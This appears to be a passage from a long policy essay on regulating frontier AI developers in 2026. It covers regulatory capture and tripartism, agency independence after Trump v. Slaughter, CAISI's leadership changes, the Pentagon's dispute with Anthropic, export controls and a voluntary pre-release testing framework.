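The reduction should reward the report without excusing the failure. Otherwise, a company that reported five similar incidents would pay very little despite having learned nothing from the first four. The Commission should also explain why it singled out OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the office's scientific advisers about loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators too. There may be good reasons to begin with these two companies, but rivals will disclose less if they conclude that the two suffered for being more open.

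### Why cooperation invites capture

Tit-for-tat works best when the same officials deal with the same firm for a long time, remember what it did and have discretion to forgive. *Tripartism* points out that these conditions also encourage capture and corruption. The usual remedies are to rotate staff, limit their discretion or give one agency responsibility for several industries, but each makes it harder for officials and firms to learn to trust each other.

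Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture with a number, α, the weight that an agency gives to the firm's payoff instead of the public's. If both sides have the same payoffs, as in the example, the agency's gain from being strict with a cooperative developer is

α(S − R) + (1 − α)(T − R)

and its gain from punishing an evasive one is

α(P − T) + (1 − α)(P − S)

Both gains shrink as α rises. The table applies the formulas to the earlier payoffs.

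| Weight on the developer's interests (α) | Gain from being strict with a cooperative developer | Gain from punishing an evasive developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | The agency is tempted to be strict with everyone |
| 0.35 | −5 | 5 | The agency rewards cooperation and punishes evasion |
| 0.5 | −20 | −10 | The agency tolerates evasion |

An agency that gives companies' interests a weight between 0.3 and 0.4 makes the best partner, because it has no wish to exploit a cooperative developer but will still punish an evasive one. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore conclude that some capture is desirable. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this would not count as regulatory capture, because the public gains from it.

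Keeping an agency in such a narrow range would be hard in practice. Nobody can measure α, and a developer that has won some sympathy has a strong incentive to seek more. Officials could drift from 0.35 to 0.5 without noticing, and Beim's report suggests that bank supervisors drifted in a similar way.

### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite's solution, tripartism, gives a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with firms and the same right to take a firm to court. The group might represent consumers, workers or people exposed to a danger. If a developer persuades officials to tolerate evasion, the group can see what happened and bring the case itself, so the developer gains much less from capturing the agency.

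The group can also influence officials without going to court. In the last row of the table, officials tolerate evasion because they would lose 10 by punishing it. If tolerating it brought public criticism equivalent to a loss of 15, they would punish the developer instead. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly argue that social disapproval of officials who give in to firms helps sustain cooperation.

Private enforcement has a long history. English courts relied heavily on private prosecutors in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. In the United States, the False Claims Act lets citizens sue companies that defraud the government. *Tripartism* reports a wave of such suits, mostly against defence contractors, after Congress strengthened the law.

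Firms can also capture the group. If the agency and the group each had a 30 percent chance of capture, and these risks were independent, both would fail only 9 percent of the time. But the risks may be linked, because a group that attends the same meetings, hires from the same companies and depends on the same donors could easily adopt the agency's views. If half of the groups paired with captured agencies were also captured, both would fail 15 percent of the time, which is still half the risk of relying on the agency alone.

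Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's position contestable, so that a rival can replace the group if it becomes too friendly with industry. They also note that a group can have influence without attending every meeting. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, where one of them worked, had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes asked only for drafts and minutes. The standards body still had a reason to warn the federation about important issues, because the federation would probably find out later and cause trouble.

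Contestability would be harder to achieve in frontier AI. Few groups outside the companies can judge a safety case, and many of those rely on developers for access or on donors with ties to the industry. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite more broadly for underestimating the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better. *Tripartism* describes its case as purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence that could settle the dispute.

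A zealous group could do as much harm as a captured one. If it sued cooperative developers over trivial breaches and reduced their payoff from 70 to 50, δ would have to exceed 0.83 instead of 0.5 for cooperation to be the better strategy. Many developers would then hand over as little as possible. *Tripartism* suggests that political parties or citizens could choose the group. Parties could name their preferred groups before an election, or every citizen could receive a voucher to support a group, and the groups that collected the most would be admitted.

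In AI, a group that checks the regulator and has the same information would be another target for spies. A workable compromise would let a few vetted people read incident reports, evaluation results and correspondence with the developer, but never hold the model's weights. They would need the right to ask a court to review the regulator's failure to act, because if they could only complain to the regulator, they would depend on the officials they are supposed to check.

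### Who brings evidence to regulators

Tripartism assumes that people outside industry have something useful to contribute. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study from the University of Washington, offers some evidence from 40 US federal consultations on AI that each led to a government response. The researchers collected 13,698 public comments, removed very short ones, duplicates and mass campaigns, and analysed the remaining 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against examples they had labelled by hand.

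Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than most other organisations did. Comments of equal length from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, which suggests that firms may leave formal arguments to their associations.

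Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made 55 percent of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society organisations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. The researchers treat this difference between businesses and universities as a lead for further study.

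The study found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information, but it leaves open whether they do so by other means. A developer can present its most persuasive data in a private briefing, where researchers cannot count it. A comment with no citations might also contain test results that only the developer has, and these could influence officials more than 50 published papers would.

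The study did not record which policies the comments supported or how they used their sources, so it goes too far in finding "clear evidence" that businesses act as "issue advocates", who push for a particular policy, while civil society groups act as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. A campaign group can cite a hundred papers that all support the same conclusion. The researchers also acknowledge that they do not know whether the citations affected any decision. They mention a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

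The results still suggest that outsiders can supply published research and legal analysis without much help. They lack confidential information about models, so giving them access to it would add more than inviting them to comment again.

### Experts, whistleblowers and courts

The EU's Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities on risks, evaluation methods and which models need the strictest rules. They serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times. The panel's alerts can lead the office to evaluate a model, but the panel cannot fine a developer, or take the office to court for not acting. Requiring the office to publish a reply to each alert, with secrets removed, would at least make inaction visible.

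The office can appoint panel members directly to evaluate models. Under the July rules, the Commission must then consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. These checks are sensible, but the Commission decides which links disqualify an expert. The checks also do not restrict what jobs experts take afterwards, although the patent study found that officials may favour firms they hope to join.

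The Advisory Forum is more a consultative body than a watchdog. It advises on standards and on practical problems with the law, and its members come from industry, universities and civil society. Because companies belong to it openly, the main concern is whether the other members have enough time and money to participate as fully.

Businesses that build products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint against its developer, and if the Commission opens proceedings as a result, it must hear their views before closing the case. The public has weaker rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool through which anyone can report the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises, but only businesses that build on the underlying models can use the channel for complaints about those models.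 Public-interest groups should have the same right to complain and be heard, because a business customer may care more about price and reliability than about the risk of a catastrophe.

Employees can report problems that outsiders cannot see. The AI Office has a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, and promises to treat their reports confidentially. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the game, whistleblowers raise the share of evasions that an agency notices. If its own checks caught 40 percent and employees reported half of the rest, it would notice 70 percent, above the 58 percent needed in the example.

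Employees will report only if they feel safe. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but European protection may help little if an American employer dismisses them. California's rules apply locally but focus on people in safety jobs, and a programmer on another team may notice the problem instead. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October may also have made staff there trust reporting channels less.

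Registers of meetings show who has access to senior officials, and such records showed that industry dominated senior Commission members' meetings on AI. They are less suited to the weekly contact between technical staff that regulation by dialogue involves. A list of dates also does not show what a company asked for or what officials conceded. The AI Office could publish a short record of each completed dialogue, stating the problem, the remedy and the deadline. It might have to delay publication until the developer had fixed a security flaw, but outsiders could eventually check whether similar companies had been treated alike.

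Courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, and they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This protects developers from overly harsh decisions better than it protects the public from overly lenient ones. Under EU law, anyone challenging a decision addressed to another party must usually show that it affects them directly and individually, which a campaign group can rarely do. A generous settlement may therefore never come before a judge, while any fine risks a lawsuit, which gives cautious officials a reason to settle.

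The Commission could reduce this imbalance without a new law by publishing proposed commitments and inviting comments before making them binding, as it already does in competition cases. Evaluators, customers and rival developers could then point out commitments that sound impressive but would change nothing. This would add a few weeks, during which the Commission could keep the model off the market in an emergency.

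## Independence from the government of the day

Even when officials are willing to fine a developer or publish an embarrassing finding, the government they work for may not want them to. A president or minister can dismiss them, cut their agency's budget or order it to keep quiet. Legislators have devised a protection against each of these, but in 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the strongest one for most regulators.

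### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves of the legal protections

The strongest protection is a law that lets the president dismiss an official only for cause, usually defined as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. In Humphrey's Executor (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in this way. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any such fault. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

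In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the president's right to remove a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner without cause and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him, and that an agency exercises this power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. The majority did not find the case close, because the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

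The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case, because of the central bank's distinct history. Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management pointed out in The Korea Times that an AI regulator would have no such history.

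A federal agency that could fine developers or order them to withdraw a model would almost certainly exercise executive power, but one that only tests and reports might not. The majority noted that an earlier case had distinguished the power to sue from "investigative and informative" powers that merely assist Congress. Congress could perhaps set up a testing laboratory outside the president's control, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. But if the law also forced developers to hand over their models, judges might decide that the laboratory was executing the law against private parties. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an AI agency power over companies and protecting it from the president.

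| Protection | What it guards against | What remains for a US agency with power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Probably nothing |
| Fixed term | A new president replacing everyone at once | The president can end the term early |
| Own budget | Cuts in retaliation for a finding | Still possible, but the president can dismiss a head who spends it in ways he dislikes |
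| Duty to publish | Suppression of a finding | Still possible, though officials may delay or classify a report |
| Votes from both parties | One party controlling every decision | Probably still possible, but it can paralyse the agency |

Independent funding protects an agency less than it seems to if the president chooses who runs the agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, who was also Trump's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

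Among safeguards for an agency's independence, a duty to publish would probably best survive a legal challenge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Congress could require an agency to release a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, so that the agency's head would have to break the law to suppress one. The head could still soften the wording, and someone would need legal standing to sue to enforce the duty.

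Junior staff may also lose protection. Mukunda describes a rule, completed by the government's personnel office in February 2026, that would let the administration remove job protections from about 50,000 civil servants who influence policy. Opponents are challenging it in court. According to the ABA Journal, Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, thought the Slaughter opinion was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The opinion did not decide that question. If she is right, a president could dismiss testing staff as easily as the director who signs their reports.

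There is a respectable case for the ruling. The majority argued that agencies independent of the president remain political because they come to depend on Congress instead, and that voters should know whom to blame when officials use their power badly. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) also welcomes the president's ability to oversee these agencies' regulations. An elected government would find it very hard to correct an independent AI agency that developers had captured. But the case is weaker for test results than for regulations. Voters can reasonably expect a new president to change how much risk the country accepts, but whether a model helped a novice to make a pathogen is a matter of fact that does not depend on who is president.

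### CAISI in 2026

The ruling did not change CAISI's position, because no law establishes CAISI or protects its director. The administration removed one director more than two months before the ruling.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he left after four days. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official thanked him and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. Caution was legitimate because Burns would have been testing the models of a company he had just left. But recusal could have addressed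 that conflict of interest, and the department did not give the conflict as its reason.

Reuters found that the Commerce Department took the announcement of CAISI's newest testing agreements off its website in May without explaining why. The Hindustan Times reports that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI testing.

Trump signed the order in June. Administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and share results within government. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

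In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across government. Its participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Chris Fall, the scientist who had replaced Burns, resigned the same month. A Commerce official said that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November it had still not named one, and Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, was also running CAISI.

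In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, ABC News noted. In October CNA relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI. In November former officials described to the Associated Press staff reporting informally to a White House office, which fits the reported plan.

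Cairncross, one of the two White House officials CAISI's leaders had been due to report to, lost his job later in November. A person familiar with the decision said Trump thought he lacked the credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

### Does closeness to power bring influence?

The administration's case for the move is that testers are more useful when they work near the people who make decisions. CNA reports that a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for it. Events in June support this argument. Transformer describes the decision to block Anthropic's models as the outcome of a contest among people close to the president, in which CAISI's technical findings had little influence.

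Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings it dislikes. There is no public evidence that it has, but outsiders could not easily tell, because the findings are no longer published. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and secrecy over consumer protection and civil rights.

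Some secrecy is justified, because an assessment that describes how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But this justifies removing details or waiting until a flaw is fixed, not stopping publication. Before the halt, CAISI had published assessments of Chinese models, whose weights anyone could already download.

The halt also differs from typical industry capture, because OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. Among officials, Cairncross's allies wanted more say over testing, while David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of models. An overseer can lose its ability to speak publicly in a struggle among officials, even when a large developer defends it.

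The UK AISI is at least as close to the head of government as CAISI would be under the October plan. Its chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. No statute protects its leaders or guarantees its existence. Yet it publishes under its own name, and Transformer credits its government links with giving it more influence than CAISI has. An agency can therefore be close to the head of government and still publish its work. But the UK AISI's freedom to publish depends on ministers continuing to allow it, and a future Prime Minister could end it without asking Parliament.

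The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from any national government. This should stop France, for example, from ordering officials to spare Mistral, the leading French developer. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and without bias, but the office has no comparable independence from the commissioners, who are politicians, adopt its most important decisions and themselves want more investment in AI.

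The office also faces pressure from Washington. In January 2026 Kratsios told a House subcommittee that the administration was defending American companies against foreign countries' "stifling regulatory regimes", as Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) records. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore become part of a trade dispute, and commissioners responsible for exports might then want the AI Office to be lenient for political reasons, even if no company had asked for leniency.

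### Agencies that promote and police

A government that wants an industry to succeed can influence an agency without a minister intervening, because the agency's legal mandate may include promoting the industry as well as regulating it. The standard example of such a dual mandate is the US Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law required it to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. By the early 1970s, experts at the commission's laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown if a reactor lost its cooling water. Critics accused the commission's managers of playing down those doubts to avoid delaying new plants.

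In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into one agency for research and promotion and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for licensing and safety. But many of the same people kept regulating. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, a presidential commission found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

Assigning nuclear safety and promotion to separate agencies gives each a clear purpose, but it may protect the public less now, because the president can direct both agencies and may care much more about promotion than safety. In 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors faster and dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Since the Slaughter ruling, such a dismissal is probably lawful.

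The Minerals Management Service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated the safety of drilling. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, many people blamed regulatory capture. They had some reason to, because the agency's inspector general had described employees accepting gifts from oil companies and having sexual relationships with industry staff.

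Christopher Carrigan doubts that capture explains the disaster. The worst misconduct took place in a Colorado office that sold the government's oil and gas, far from the people who regulated drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, although some officials on the safety side in Louisiana had also accepted gifts. Politicians of both parties had wanted more offshore production. Congress let a long-standing ban on drilling in many areas lapse in 2008, and three weeks before the explosion President Obama proposed opening new areas. Carrigan's account explains why an agency would neglect safety even if all its staff were honest, which the gifts cannot explain. Elected politicians could see leases and revenue every year and welcomed them, while safety attracted little notice until it failed.

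The government later split leasing, revenue and safety among three offices. Carrigan's work suggests that this was only a partial remedy, because the offices still had to coordinate and political demand for oil continued.

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department for similar reasons, Transformer reports, since the department's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. They have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon). Each would bring conflicts of its own. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Pentagon is a major customer that has already tried to punish one developer. A move would mostly exchange one conflict for another unless Congress also gave CAISI a clear duty to test and publish.

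Governments can acquire a financial interest in other ways. At the January hearing, Zoe Lofgren criticised the administration for taking stakes in technology companies such as the chip maker Intel. She also asked whether federal agencies were still paying for xAI's chatbot, Grok, after it produced sexual images of people without their consent. A government gains when a company it owns shares in rises in value, and it may be slow to declare a product unsafe if it relies on that product.

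### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A large customer can also put pressure on a developer. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 War Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security" and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

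Officials argued on security grounds that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations, and that Anthropic might alter or disable its model at a critical moment. The first argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, as any customer may. But a supply-chain designation also restricts what military contractors may use, and its main purpose is to keep out suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Mitchell reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was too dangerous to deal with.

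Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended Trump's instruction to agencies and one version of the designation. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its technology during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. The two orders left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies while the litigation continued.

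The early rulings gave Anthropic limited protection. A judge blocked part of the punishment within a month, but the company still lost military business before any court had made a final ruling on whether the designation was lawful. A smaller developer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms rather than take that risk.

The dispute may also have affected the government's own testing. Several accounts suggest that officials removed Burns because of the dispute. If so, a disagreement over a military contract deprived CAISI of a director it had chosen for his expertise.

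### The June export-control order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic took both offline, so American customers lost access too. By 27 June Lutnick had allowed some companies and agencies to use Mythos again, saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026). The remaining restrictions ended on 1 July.

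The security concern arose when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found something about Fable 5 that alarmed the White House. The government released few details. Anthropic replied that other models, including some that anyone could download, could do the same things. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, many cybersecurity experts who had seen the researchers' report thought the government had overreacted.

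The order could still have been justified. Officials may have had classified information that those experts lacked, and a short suspension is a reasonable response to a danger nobody yet understands. But the government did not publish a test that the models had failed or a standard that Anthropic later met, so when Lutnick lifted the restrictions, the public had to take his word that the company had solved the problem.

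Personal relations seem to have mattered too. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the order partly to a breakdown in relations between Anthropic and officials, and compares this breakdown with the Pentagon dispute, in which negotiators had also disliked each other. A White House official denied any link with that dispute and said the administration's "hands were tied". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Each side had reason to favour its own account, but neither suggested that a published rule had settled the matter.

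### A voluntary framework that is hard to refuse

The executive order Trump signed in June asks developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. This is meant to let officials see what a model can do, particularly in cyberattacks, before criminals can use it. The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

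Yet developers could see what had happened to Anthropic. When the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems broadly right, because although developers need no permit, they have good reason not to launch a model over officials' objections if officials can use export controls to take it offline.

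The voluntary framework has advantages. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and officials who discover a dangerous ability cannot wait for one. A request is also quicker to withdraw than a regulation. But developers can face much the same delay as they would under a statutory licence, without the published criteria, deadline, written reasons and right of appeal that a licence would normally include. If a developer gives in to a request, judges also have no formal decision to review.

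The First Amendment limits some informal pressure by officials. In 2018, after a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated breaches if it stopped working with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously in NRA v. Vullo (2024) that this, if true, was unconstitutional. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten one party to punish or suppress another's speech. To tell threats from persuasion, courts consider the official's tone and powers, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Department of Financial Services will also house New York's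 new AI office.

The decision in NRA v. Vullo would help a developer if officials threatened to block its model because its chief executive had criticised the president. It would probably help much less if officials asked for a month's delay because the model was good at hacking, since they could point to a genuine danger and courts have not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech. A developer that won might still get no compensation. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next launch also has a strong reason not to sue.

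### Why unpublished criteria reward courtship

Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $10 million. If the government publishes its criteria, the developer knows which problem to fix, so an extra round of safety work might shorten the review by ten days and be worth up to $100 million. A well-connected adviser might save only one day, worth $10 million. If the criteria are secret, the developer must guess what officials care about, and the same safety work might save one day on average. The adviser, who can find out what is worrying the president's staff, might save five. The developer would then rationally pay up to $50 million for the adviser and only $10 million for the safety work.

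In such a system, access to officials matters most to companies whose models the government may block. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, helped to reopen communication with Anthropic after Bessent raised concerns about Mythos and the financial system. Boak and O'Brien's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that she had planned to meet Anthropic's chief executive in April. After the June order, Wiles and Bessent pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. They may have been right to do so, but a start-up with an equally safe model would have struggled to reach either of them, so hiring people from the president's party looks like a sensible investment.

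Officials also have discretion over a developer's competitors. In July 2026 the administration was debating restrictions on Chinese models, which many American companies use because they are cheaper. Sacks argued that the push mainly served a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Chinese models do raise real security concerns, and officials who worried about innovation had defeated earlier proposals. Still, a security restriction with no published standard could give large American developers the protection from competition that Stigler expected industries to seek, and outsiders would not be able to tell whether security concerns or lobbying had decided the matter.

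Broad discretion can therefore produce both dangers at once. Officials can punish a developer that annoys them, so developers court officials, and the successful ones gain influence over the rules. Power has moved towards the president, but not necessarily away from industry. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its members include the FTC's chairman, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). After the Slaughter ruling, a company that wants to influence the FTC may find it more efficient to lobby the White House.

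Congress can expose some of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and, according to Lau and colleagues, have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry, among other subjects. Subpoenas could obtain evaluations that CAISI no longer publishes, as well as correspondence about individual models. The inquiries will also serve the opposition's interests, and they will come after the decisions they examine.

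Publishing the criteria would do more to reduce what companies gain by courting officials. The government could state which abilities will lead it to ask for a delay, who decides and how long the delay can last, while keeping its test questions classified. So far it has been more precise about what companies must do than about its own testing. On 3 December the White House announced that signatories of its voluntary accord would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In early November, The Information had reported that the administration was refusing to release information on how its own testing framework worked.
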